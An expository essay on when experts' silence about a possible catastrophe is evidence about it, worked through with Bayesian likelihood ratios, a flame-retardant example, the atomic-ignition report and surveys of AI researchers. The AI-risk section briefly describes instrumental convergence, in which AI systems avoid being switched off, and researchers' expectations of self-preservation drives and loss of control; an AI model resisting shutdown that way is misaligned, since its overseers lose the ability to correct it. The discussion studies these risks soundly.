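# Interpreting expert neglect of a risk as evidence about its importance

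## What it means for experts to neglect a risk

Experts neglect a risk when the people best placed to judge a possible catastrophe have published little or nothing on it. The term does not imply blame. The experts may have overlooked the danger, dismissed it in conversation without writing anything down, or deliberately kept quiet about it. Philosophers call an inference from this lack of publications an argument from silence. Such arguments matter in social epistemology (the study of how people gain knowledge from one another), the theory of evidence, and research on risks to humanity as a whole.

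In an invented example, Anna, a chemistry graduate who does not work in research, reads an essay about a flame retardant in synthetic fabrics. The writer claims that washing carries the retardant to the sea, where it breaks down into a compound that stops plankton from taking up iron. The compound would build up for decades without visible effect. Past some threshold, the plankton would die off, followed by the fisheries and a good part of the world's food supply. Anna can follow every step and finds no mistake. She spends an evening searching journals and finds papers on the retardant in house dust and papers on plankton and iron, but none connecting the retardant to plankton.

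When experts neglect a risk, one person might conclude that it isn't serious, because otherwise experts would be working on it, while another might conclude that it deserves more attention because nobody is working on it.

The two pieces of advice answer different questions. The first friend's is about how likely the catastrophe is. The second's is about how much one more researcher would achieve, which some philanthropists consider when they use "neglectedness" to choose causes. Both friends can be right, because experts' silence may be evidence that the danger is less likely and still leave the first researcher with far more to discover than the hundredth. But neither answer settles the other question, so neglect is no reason to think the retardant more dangerous, and the argument that experts would be working on a real danger does not show that a month of study would be a waste.

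The first friend's reasoning has a counterpart in philanthropy. The charity evaluator GiveWell reasons in *Broad market efficiency* (2013) that people gain recognition, pride and sometimes money from doing good, so somebody has probably taken the easiest opportunities already. Experience had led it toward this view. In 2012 its staff identified meta-research, the study of how to improve research, as a promising area that no major foundation seemed to work on. When they looked more closely, they found several interested major funders, and others who paid for such projects as part of their work on a particular field. They were also surprised that some "farfetched" catastrophes already had funding, including tens of millions of dollars for asteroid detection. GiveWell concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising idea that everyone ignores, though many are underfunded.

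That is decent evidence that gaps are often smaller than they look. It is weaker evidence about real gaps, because the catastrophic risks in GiveWell's sample were ones that others had already brought to its attention, so a risk with no advocates would have been left out.

### Risk, importance and the claim under test

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) distinguishes four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and its expectation value, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. If a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, "the risk" can mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10%. If 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death, the expectation value is 0.2 deaths. For clarity, this section uses "risk" for the event and "importance" for its expectation value.

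Hansson doubts that this number captures everything that matters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both give one expected death, yet a cautious person may have moral reasons to put more effort into preventing the first. This seems a fair objection about catastrophes, but it concerns how much to care about a given probability and doesn't address how experts' silence should change our estimate of that probability.

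An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of comparable size. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines it as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival definitions, which differ, for example, on whether to count the loss in expected value or in potential. Anna's retardant would probably not meet any of these definitions, since humanity could recover from a collapse of fisheries, but the collapse would still be a catastrophe.

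The expert community for a risk consists of the people whose training and ordinary work would let them tell whether the mechanism holds. For Anna, that includes marine chemists, plankton biologists and toxicologists, though possibly nobody is all three.

She wants to test the claim "this risk is serious", where a serious risk is a catastrophe with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century. The threshold is a convention, but she needs one because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, applies to claims that are either true or false, and "this is worrying" is too vague for that. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance means eight million expected deaths. A 1 in 2,000 chance falls below the threshold but still means four million.

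Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The first is the chance of the catastrophe, meaning the figure that a thorough and competent study would produce. The second is Anna's confidence that this figure is at least 1 in 1,000. She can be 10% confident that the risk is serious without thinking that the plankton have a 10% chance of dying off. Both probabilities depend on what people know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people then feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

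### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Write $H$ for "this risk is serious" and $S$ for "the experts have published nothing on it". Bayes' rule in odds form, which Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply to silence in general, then reads:

$$\frac{P(H\mid S)}{P(\neg H\mid S)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S\mid \neg H)}$$

Here $P(H\mid S)$ is the probability of $H$ given $S$, and $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. The left side gives the odds that the risk is serious after Anna takes the silence into account. The first fraction on the right gives her starting odds, which come from her starting probability. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the silence if the risk is serious divided by its probability if the risk is not serious. A ratio below 1 lowers her confidence, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio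 of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the essay alone leaves Anna 10% confident that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks experts would have stayed silent with probability 30% if the risk were serious and 90% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is one third, so their silence lowers the odds to 1 to 27 and her confidence to about 3.6%. Suppose she then learns that marine chemists and plankton biologists hardly ever read each other's work, and raises her estimate of the probability of silence about a serious risk from 30% to 80%. The ratio becomes 8/9, and the silence lowers her confidence from 10% to only about 9%.

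The likelihood ratio therefore depends almost entirely on how probable silence would be if the risk were serious. The probability of silence if the risk were not serious is usually high, because experts seldom write papers about dangers they think imaginary. Bostrom, who was surprised at how little systematic work existed on existential risks, suggested three partial explanations: many of the gravest risks come from future technologies that people have only begun to understand, the subject is speculative and crosses disciplines, and people dislike thinking about something so depressing. Each of these would keep experts quiet about a serious risk, which raises the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not above it. Bostrom had other reasons for being confident that the subject mattered; he called its importance "undeniable" before asking why so few people worked on it.

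Silence can be evidence for a claim. Young and colleagues note that a partner who says nothing when accused of an affair looks guiltier, because an innocent partner would be more likely to deny it. But speech and silence cannot both be evidence for the same claim. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". His reasoning would be consistent only if an act of sabotage would have been reassuring.

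Anyone who would have found an expert literature alarming must find its absence at least slightly reassuring, because the two possible results have to average out to the confidence they started with. On Anna's original figures, the chance that she would find no papers was 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 84%. Finding none lowered her confidence to about 3.6%, while finding some would have raised it to about 44%. Weighted by their chances, these results (84% of 3.6%, plus 16% of 44%) average to the 10% she began with.

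### When an argument from silence is sound

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, borrows two arguments from the logician Douglas Walton. Both begin "I have no evidence that p" and end "so p is false". The missing step is "if p were true, I would have evidence of it" in the sound version, and "if p were true, I would still have no evidence of it" in the fallacious one. Real cases mostly lie between the two, so Stephens restates the point in probabilities. If evidence is more probable when a claim is true than when it is false, then searching for that evidence and failing to find it must lower the probability of the claim, though the proof does not show by how much.

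Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks around it, probably no bear came by. This inference fails if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, or if nobody has looked outside. Similarly, if nobody has tested a drug for side effects, the absence of known side effects isn't even slight evidence that it is safe. Anna's search has the same limitation because she searched for papers rather than studying plankton herself. Her search is evidence about plankton only if someone else studied them in a way that would have revealed the damage and led to a publication.

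The extreme case is a china teapot that Russell (1952), in *Is There a God?*, imagined orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could disprove it, but Russell thought it nonsense to call doubt presumptuous for that reason. He argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts the dogma. Young and colleagues analyze the example using likelihoods. People on Earth would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of evidence doesn't change the probability that it exists. That probability is still very low, but the reasons, such as nobody having launched a teapot, belong in the starting probability.

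Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, uses research on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, as an example of when experts' silence about a risk is most informative. In 1987 Brown and colleagues reported a 15-year investigation in France of scrapie and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a human brain disease, along with a review of the world literature. They found no evidence that scrapie passes to people. Cummings argues that this silence gave strong grounds for concluding that it does not, because the body of knowledge was close to complete and the researchers had searched all of it. British scientists then relied on the result, by analogy, when they assessed the danger to humans from BSE, or mad cow disease. The silence was good evidence about scrapie but did not apply to BSE, a new disease that nobody had followed for 15 years and that turned out to infect people.

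Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a result that fits Anna's position more closely, because it concerns missing arguments. Suppose nobody knows how many good arguments for a claim exist, but a larger number would make the claim more probable and would make it more probable that someone had found one. Suppose also that if the number were known, learning whether anyone had found one would not change the claim's probability. Then the failure to find any lowers the claim's probability. The result doesn't apply if nobody is looking, because the number of arguments then has no effect on the chance of finding one.

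Eva and Hartmann warn against "selective epistemic vision". A person who counts the missing arguments for a claim has to count the missing arguments against it too, and Anna found no paper showing that the retardant is harmless. The missing arguments for the danger are stronger evidence, however, because a toxicologist who believed in it would have a strong reason to publish, while one who thought it absurd would usually work on something else. Experts have more reason to publish a rebuttal once an alarm becomes prominent. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed polymer of water, might replace all the natural water on Earth and destroy life; as Hansson recounts, scientists soon showed that polywater does not exist. If Anna's essay had appeared in *Nature*, the lack of any rebuttal would be much more surprising.

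In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that absence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. He objects that scientists who study the deep past regularly argue from absent evidence, though they seldom expect to find any. The odds form can account for part of this. If a trace had a 5% chance of turning up when a claim is true and a 1% chance when it is false, its absence gives a ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which is very weak evidence against the claim. Brewer argues that appeals to absence are still worth making because they give researchers a framework for investigating the surrounding assumptions. This may be more useful to Anna than the ratio, which will hardly change her view, whereas asking whether any laboratory measures the compound in seawater might.

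### Silence as higher-order evidence

The experts' silence is also evidence about the quality of Anna's own reasoning. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how good or complete one's other evidence is. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that philosophers sometimes use the term for evidence about whether a person responds reliably to their evidence, and sometimes for evidence about which opinions their evidence supports.

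The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the usual example. A pilot works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk oxygen shortage. She knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should become less confident about the fuel. Others reply that thin air has no bearing on how much fuel she has, and some of them think she should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. A problem with this last position is that, after several such flights, she could count her own answers as correct and conclude from this excellent record that altitude never affected her.

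Anna does not need to settle that dispute. Thin air has no connection with the fuel, but what marine chemists publish depends at least a little on what happens in the sea, so she can use a likelihood ratio to account for their silence, as she would for any other evidence. Their silence is also higher-order evidence, because an essay that persuades a chemistry graduate may contain an error that a plankton biologist would quickly spot. But if she has already lowered the odds because experts would have written up a sound argument, she should not lower them again because the argument is probably unsound, since that would count the same evidence twice.

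If she finds that nobody has looked into the risk, the higher-order evidence is different, because her 10% estimate rests on a single essay. She can leave it at 10%, but one competent paper should be able to change it a lot.

Anna next needs to find out whether anyone examined the mechanism and rejected it and, if not, whether the experts would have noticed the danger and spoken up. She can then look for motives that might bias the experts or the essay's writer, and choose a starting probability more carefully than she chose her first 10%. Only then is it worth calculating how much the experts' silence should change that probability, and deciding how much study the risk deserves.

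## Checking whether a risk was overlooked or examined and rejected

Anna has found no paper that connects the retardant to plankton, but there are at least five possible explanations for that. Perhaps nobody thought of the mechanism. Perhaps a plankton biologist heard about it and dismissed it as absurd. A toxicologist may have worked through it, found a tiny effect and not written it up because the result was dull. The manufacturer may have found a serious effect and withheld the study. Or oceanographers may have settled the question years ago, in papers on iron chemistry that never mention flame retardants.

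These histories should lead to very different estimates. On Anna's original figures, experts would stay silent about 30% of serious risks and 90% of the others. Suppose she took 1,000 serious risks and 1,000 others, all resembling hers, and could find out the reason for each silence. The counts below are invented, but they add up to the 300 serious risks and 900 others that experts would not mention.

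| What lies behind the silence | Serious risks | Other risks | Likelihood ratio | Anna's confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody considered it | 200 | 200 | 1 | 10% |
| Experts dismissed it informally | 50 | 400 | 1/8 | 1.4% |
| Experts examined it and found it small | 5 | 250 | 1/50 | 0.2% |
| Experts found it serious and did not publish | 20 | 2 | 10 | 53% |
| Another field knows it under another name | 25 | 48 | about 1/2 | Depends on what that field found |

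The two counts for "nobody considered it" are equal because the compound would build up without visible effect, so a real danger would have been no more likely to draw attention than an imaginary one. The counts would differ for a risk that leaves obvious traces.

Informal dismissal is harder to score because its strength as evidence depends on the expert's reason. If an expert rejects the essay in one sentence because they know the compound breaks down within an hour in salt water, that sentence is nearly as strong evidence as a study. Anna learns very little from an expert who rejects it because it sounds like a film plot. The 1/8 is an average over both kinds of dismissal.

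If she learned that experts were keeping quiet about a danger they knew to be serious, she would be much more confident that the risk is important, but she needs some evidence of this before she assumes it. By these counts, it explains fewer than one in 200 cases of expert silence.

Anna's earlier figure of 3.6% is an average over all these histories, and a few days of searching can move her estimate well above or below it.

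### Searching for an earlier examination

Anna should start by repeating her search with the terms used in every field that might have studied the problem. Oceanographers might write about "iron limitation" or "organic ligands", regulators about "chronic toxicity to algae", and chemists might use only the systematic name of the breakdown product. A common mistake is to conclude that nobody has studied a subject because nobody has used one's own words for it. A matching word can also mislead. The papers on the retardant in house dust are about people who breathe it in, not about its effects in the sea.

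Once she finds any mention of the mechanism, she should follow the citations back to the first one to see whether somebody studied it or everybody is repeating a remark. Five papers that call the compound harmless to marine life may all rest on one test in which algae spent four days in iron-rich water. They would then count as only one finding, and it wouldn't address the essay's claim, which is about water where iron is scarce.

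Reviews and official assessments are useful because their authors often list what they left out. The reason for an exclusion matters more than the exclusion itself. "We omit this pathway because the compound does not reach the sea" is a rejection Anna can check. "Outside the scope of this assessment" usually means that nobody examined the risk, though people eager to dismiss a worry tend to read it as a rejection.

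Finally, she should write to a few specialists and ask whether they have met the argument before she asks whether they agree with it. Most experts will give an opinion if asked, even on an argument they have only just heard, and the usual error is to report that first reaction as the verdict of the field. If a biologist answers that she has never met the argument and doubts it, Anna has an informal dismissal, and a good follow-up is to ask which step fails. If the biologist remembers that a colleague looked into it in the 1990s, Anna can try to trace that work.

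If all of this turns up nothing, it becomes more likely that nobody considered the risk. That never becomes certain, because someone may have studied it and kept the work private.

### A risk that physicists examined: igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire. As Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the fear was that the explosion would heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that would make neighbouring nuclei fuse in turn. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, thought this very unlikely and soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in the magazine Nautilus. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough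 to travel to Michigan to discuss the risk with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot air cools. They concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the bomb was safe.

So the risk was first dismissed informally, though by about the best-qualified person alive. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examined it fully in a secret report at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test.

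Their calculation compared two rates. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which fast-moving fragments carry away. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them, which favours more fusion. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and electrons that swerve near a nucleus emit X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes. A fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it off. The three physicists therefore calculated, for each temperature $T$, what they called the safety factor:

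$$F(T)=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss at } T}{\text{rate of energy production at } T}$$

If $F$ is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. They found it above 1 at every temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which was the weak point in the analysis. The three therefore exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts, that all of this energy went into heating, and that nuclei fused whenever they touched. In one version of the calculation, they even ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. They also considered how a bomb could heat enough air, and found that in a large hot region the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light.

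The report was only partly reassuring. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, and the authors limited their conclusion about attainable temperatures to the bombs "now under consideration". They ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In the early 1950s, as Wiescher and Langanke describe, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei. The results showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first nuclear test, and the air did not ignite. The measurements are arguably better evidence than the 1961 test, because nobody would have survived to record the result if the air had ignited.

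Physicists wrote little about the question afterwards, and their silence is strong evidence that the 1946 report was sound. Astrophysicists use the same methods to calculate fusion in stars, so many people could have spotted an error, and anyone who did would have had an important paper to publish. Experts could also defend the conclusion when it was challenged. In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, revived the warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe published a rebuttal within a year, and in 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a new calculation that ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans. They found that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

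An outsider in 1955 would have found this much harder to check. The report was still secret, and remained secret until 1973 according to Nautilus or 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke. Bethe had addressed the question publicly in the *Bulletin* in March 1946, but few people outside the weapons programme knew of the fear before a magazine article in 1959. The Oak Ridge measurements were also easy to miss. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the team directly why the data were wanted. An outsider might have found their results by searching for nitrogen fusion, but probably not by searching for burning air. Insiders also remained concerned as the bombs grew during the test programme, despite the lack of public discussion.

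A rejection covers only the conditions that somebody examined, and this applies to Anna too. If a chemist cleared the retardant in 1995, when factories made a hundredth of what they make now, she would need to know how the result changes with the amount.

### Experts who had not met the argument

AI researchers have been in a very different position on existential risk from AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out how many of them knew the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field received 111 responses, and 87 respondents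 reached the last third of the questions. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

The respondents first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

The two safety terms that matter most here are instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess can do their jobs only while running, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people. Field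 found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the same was true of 58% for scalable oversight. Yet 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

The familiarity questions partly measure vocabulary. On the same scale, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, which machine learning researchers do all the time. And 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, so some respondents seem to have known the idea without the name. As for the 77%, 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.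 The two statements are compatible, but the overlap makes the endorsement weaker than the 77% suggests by itself.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The evidence is correlational. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

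Self-selection could explain much of this. The safety researchers, ten people at most, came largely from a fellowship for people who already worry about AI. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew the terms well, as their work suggests, then by a rough calculation they could account for most of the −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

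Differences in who chose to respond may also have skewed the results. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been likelier to respond, which would make the 77% too high and the 63% too low. Well-informed sceptics may also be missing. Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in a much larger survey in 2023 because he objected to how it framed the questions. If people like him stay away, the sceptics who do respond will seem less informed than sceptics in general are.

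An extreme case shows how large such effects might be. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when the organizers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience a similar question. The wording, the date and the respondents' professions also differed, but most people at that event had presumably come because the subject already concerned them.

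Causation could also run the other way. Someone who finds the risk plausible will read about it and learn the terms, while someone who thinks human-level AI is a century off has no reason to. Field's reading test is relevant here because participants were assigned readings at random. Their views barely changed, whether they read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a magazine article that left out existential risk. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people sceptical, because reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from knowing a literature, and about 20 people per passage is too few to reveal a modest effect.

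Field's explanation of scepticism therefore remains a guess. The finding that many experts did not know the arguments by name is better supported, and it is enough to distinguish this case from that of atmospheric ignition. Nuclear physicists had a calculation to support their decision to stop discussing that risk. An AI researcher who said nothing about catastrophic risk might have thought it through, but quite possibly had dismissed it after reading a headline or never considered it. That silence therefore deserved a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than the physicists' silence did.

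### How far attention to AI risk had changed by late 2026

The research group AI Impacts reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the share of machine learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. In 2023 it was 70%, according to The Decoder. Almost all of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

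Researchers can want others to do more research on a danger while rarely thinking about it themselves. In 2024 a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?". In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". This fits with the 2023 survey better than it may seem to, because a researcher can write "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction and still name something else when asked what worries them most.

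By 2026 many experts were raising the subject unprompted. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing that research. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

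People who sign statements are even more self-selected than people who answer surveys, so none of this evidence shows what a typical researcher thinks. It does show that experts no longer neglect AI risk. Someone who argued in 2015 that AI could hardly be dangerous because AI experts weren't talking about the danger was starting from a premise that was at least roughly true. By late 2026 that premise was false, and an argument against the risk had to address what the experts were saying.

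It is harder to tell how far the typical researcher's estimate has moved. In July 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results of the group's 2024 survey "should be out soon". But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with human expert answers that still came from October 2023.

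## Judging whether the experts would have noticed

Suppose Anna's wider search and letters to specialists turn up no sign that anyone considered the retardant's effect on plankton. That is reassuring only if somebody would probably have considered a real danger. Her earlier figures assumed that experts overlook serious risks of this type as often as harmless ones. That assumption could be wrong if even one laboratory routinely measured the compound in the open ocean, so she should check it.

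People make the same kind of judgment when they draw conclusions from a lack of news. In an article for the Illinois Times, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely conclude that it hasn't. But when Goldberg told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, the friend denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now. Poverty had fallen, but journalists had written relatively little about it.

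Goldberg's term for what the friend lacked is coverage, which here means the degree to which a community would find a fact of a given kind and pass it on to you. His book *Relying on Others* (2010) sets out five conditions under which a person can know that something is false from not having heard of it. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his names for them, which amount to the following:

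- Source existence: some group is in a position to discover and report facts of this kind.
- Reliable coverage: the group would in fact discover and report them.
- Sufficient interval: it has had enough time to do so.
- Silence: it has reported nothing.
- Receptivity: you would have come across its report.

Goldberg offers these as jointly sufficient for knowledge, so silence can still be weak evidence when some of them hold only partly.

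### Applying the conditions to the retardant

Anna can be most confident about silence, since she has spent days looking for a report under every name she could think of. Her search also helps with receptivity, because someone who searches the journals is in a better position than someone who waits for the news. Goldberg notes that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people were wrong to assume that their newspapers kept them fully informed of the known health risks.

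Even so, a report has to reach the journals. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss what the philosopher Axel Gelfert calls "epistemic penetration", the requirement that evidence spread beyond its original source. News, for example, often passes from reporters in the field to global agencies and then to national ones. In Anna's case, the evidence might have to pass from a technician's measurements into a paper and then into a database. If it stopped with the technician, Anna wouldn't find it.

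When a risk crosses disciplines, source existence requires somebody who knows at least two neighbouring steps of the argument, and there may be very few such people. Thousands of people study the chemistry and biology of the sea, but each step of the essay's argument, from washing machines to fisheries, could have a busy field of its own while nobody works on the whole chain. A plankton biologist who has never heard of the compound has no reason to test whether it interferes with iron.

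Reliable coverage is hardest to establish for a catastrophe that has never happened. In Goldberg's article, one assumption behind the no news shortcut is that the facts are readily observable, as whether the Eiffel Tower is standing is to anyone in Paris. Scientists can't observe a threshold that the ocean hasn't reached, and could only infer it from concentrations, laboratory experiments and models. They might notice a plankton die-off within weeks but take decades to work out that one was coming, and a warning would be of little use once the die-off was visible.

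Experts may not have had enough time to notice a new risk. Suppose the relevant scientists have a 5% chance each year of spotting a real danger. The chance that they have spotted it after $t$ years is $1-0.95^{t}$, which is 19% after four years and 79% after thirty. Silence about a flame retardant that came into use four years ago is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than silence about one that factories have used since the 1990s. But if no routine measurement or experiment could reveal the effect, the yearly chance is zero, and thirty years of silence are no stronger evidence than four.

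Moderate doubts about several conditions add up quickly. Suppose Anna thinks it 90% likely that some group works close enough to the mechanism, 50% likely that such a group would eventually spot a real danger, 70% likely that it would have done so by now, and 90% likely that she would then have found the report. Multiplying these gives 28%, so the experts would be silent about a serious risk 72% of the time, not 30% as she first guessed. If they would still be silent about a harmless retardant 90% of the time, their silence lowers her confidence that the risk is serious from 10% to about 8%, compared with 3.6% on her original figures. This also assumes that everyone who noticed the danger would speak, which social pressure can prevent.

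### When missing evidence counts as evidence of absence

Pedersen and Kallestrup combine source existence, reliable coverage and sufficient interval into one condition, which a source meets if it tracks whether something is true and makes the relevant evidence available. They avoid Goldberg's language of investigating and reporting because it suits people better than it suits eyesight or other sources that aren't agents. Their wording is useful to Anna because some of her sources are instruments. A satellite that measures ocean colour, for example, can track a plankton die-off but not the earlier buildup of a compound in the water.

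They then describe good coverage with a schema. Write $E(p)$ for "Anna has evidence that $p$, because she relies on this source". For a high proportion of claims $p$,

$$E(p)\leftrightarrow p$$

In words, she has such evidence if and only if the claim is true. Now suppose she has no evidence for $p$. If $p$ were true she would have some, so $p$ is false and $\neg p$ is true. But the schema applies to $\neg p$ as well, so she has evidence for $\neg p$:

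$$\neg E(p)\rightarrow \neg p\rightarrow E(\neg p)$$

With a source this good, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Pedersen and Kallestrup show that the result also holds for evidence good enough to justify belief. The restriction to "a high proportion" of claims allows for mistakes, such as the obituary of George H. W. Bush that *Der Spiegel* put online in December 2012, while he was still alive.

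The same restriction causes trouble for Anna. Suppose marine scientists would discover 95 out of every 100 true claims about pollution harming sea life. The five they miss may not be random. If all five involve mechanisms that connect textile chemistry to iron uptake, the scientists would miss every claim like the essay's despite their excellent coverage of pollution in general. Anna has to judge the experts on claims that would be discovered in a similar way to the essay's, which may be a much smaller class than "marine pollution".

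She also needs reasons to trust the coverage that don't depend on the experts' silence. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, argues that reasoning from ignorance can give knowledge when one knows *independently* that one would have known if the conclusion were false. So Anna can't use the lack of reports of similar dangers as evidence that marine scientists would have spotted this one. She could instead look for chemicals that turned out to harm sea life in unexpected ways, and see how long each was in use before the first paper on the harm. This record would still make the experts look somewhat quicker to notice harms than they are, because it leaves out any they have yet to discover.

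### Whether experts must answer every objection

So far the question has been whether experts would discover a fact, but Anna is also considering an argument. Philosophers disagree about what a layperson may conclude when experts leave an argument unanswered. Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that other people are justified in believing experts only if the experts visibly answer even poor objections. Levy sets out and rejects Joshi's reasoning in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026).

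The dispute starts from John Stuart Mill's defence of free debate. Mill thought people need open debate to be confident of their views on morals, religion and politics, while scientists can establish scientific claims from evidence and reasoning alone. Ava Thomas Wright replied that laypeople can't assess that evidence. They have to trust experts, which requires assurance that the experts can answer any objection that might undermine the proof. Laypeople can't tell which objections those are, so nobody should censor any objection, even a bad one. Joshi went further and argued that experts must give their answers in public. He also applied the argument to experts themselves, because each specialises in something very narrow and has to trust others about the rest.

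If Joshi is right, an unanswered essay should trouble Anna, and it should trouble a plankton biologist who can't check the chemistry. Levy points out that the demand defeats itself. People who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good answer from a bad one either, so public answers couldn't give them the assurance that Joshi wants. He thinks they don't need it. They can rely on a version of Goldberg's principle, that experts would have dealt with the objection by now if it were a good one, provided they are justified in believing three things:

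1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have changed it.
3. If it had changed expert opinion, they would have heard.

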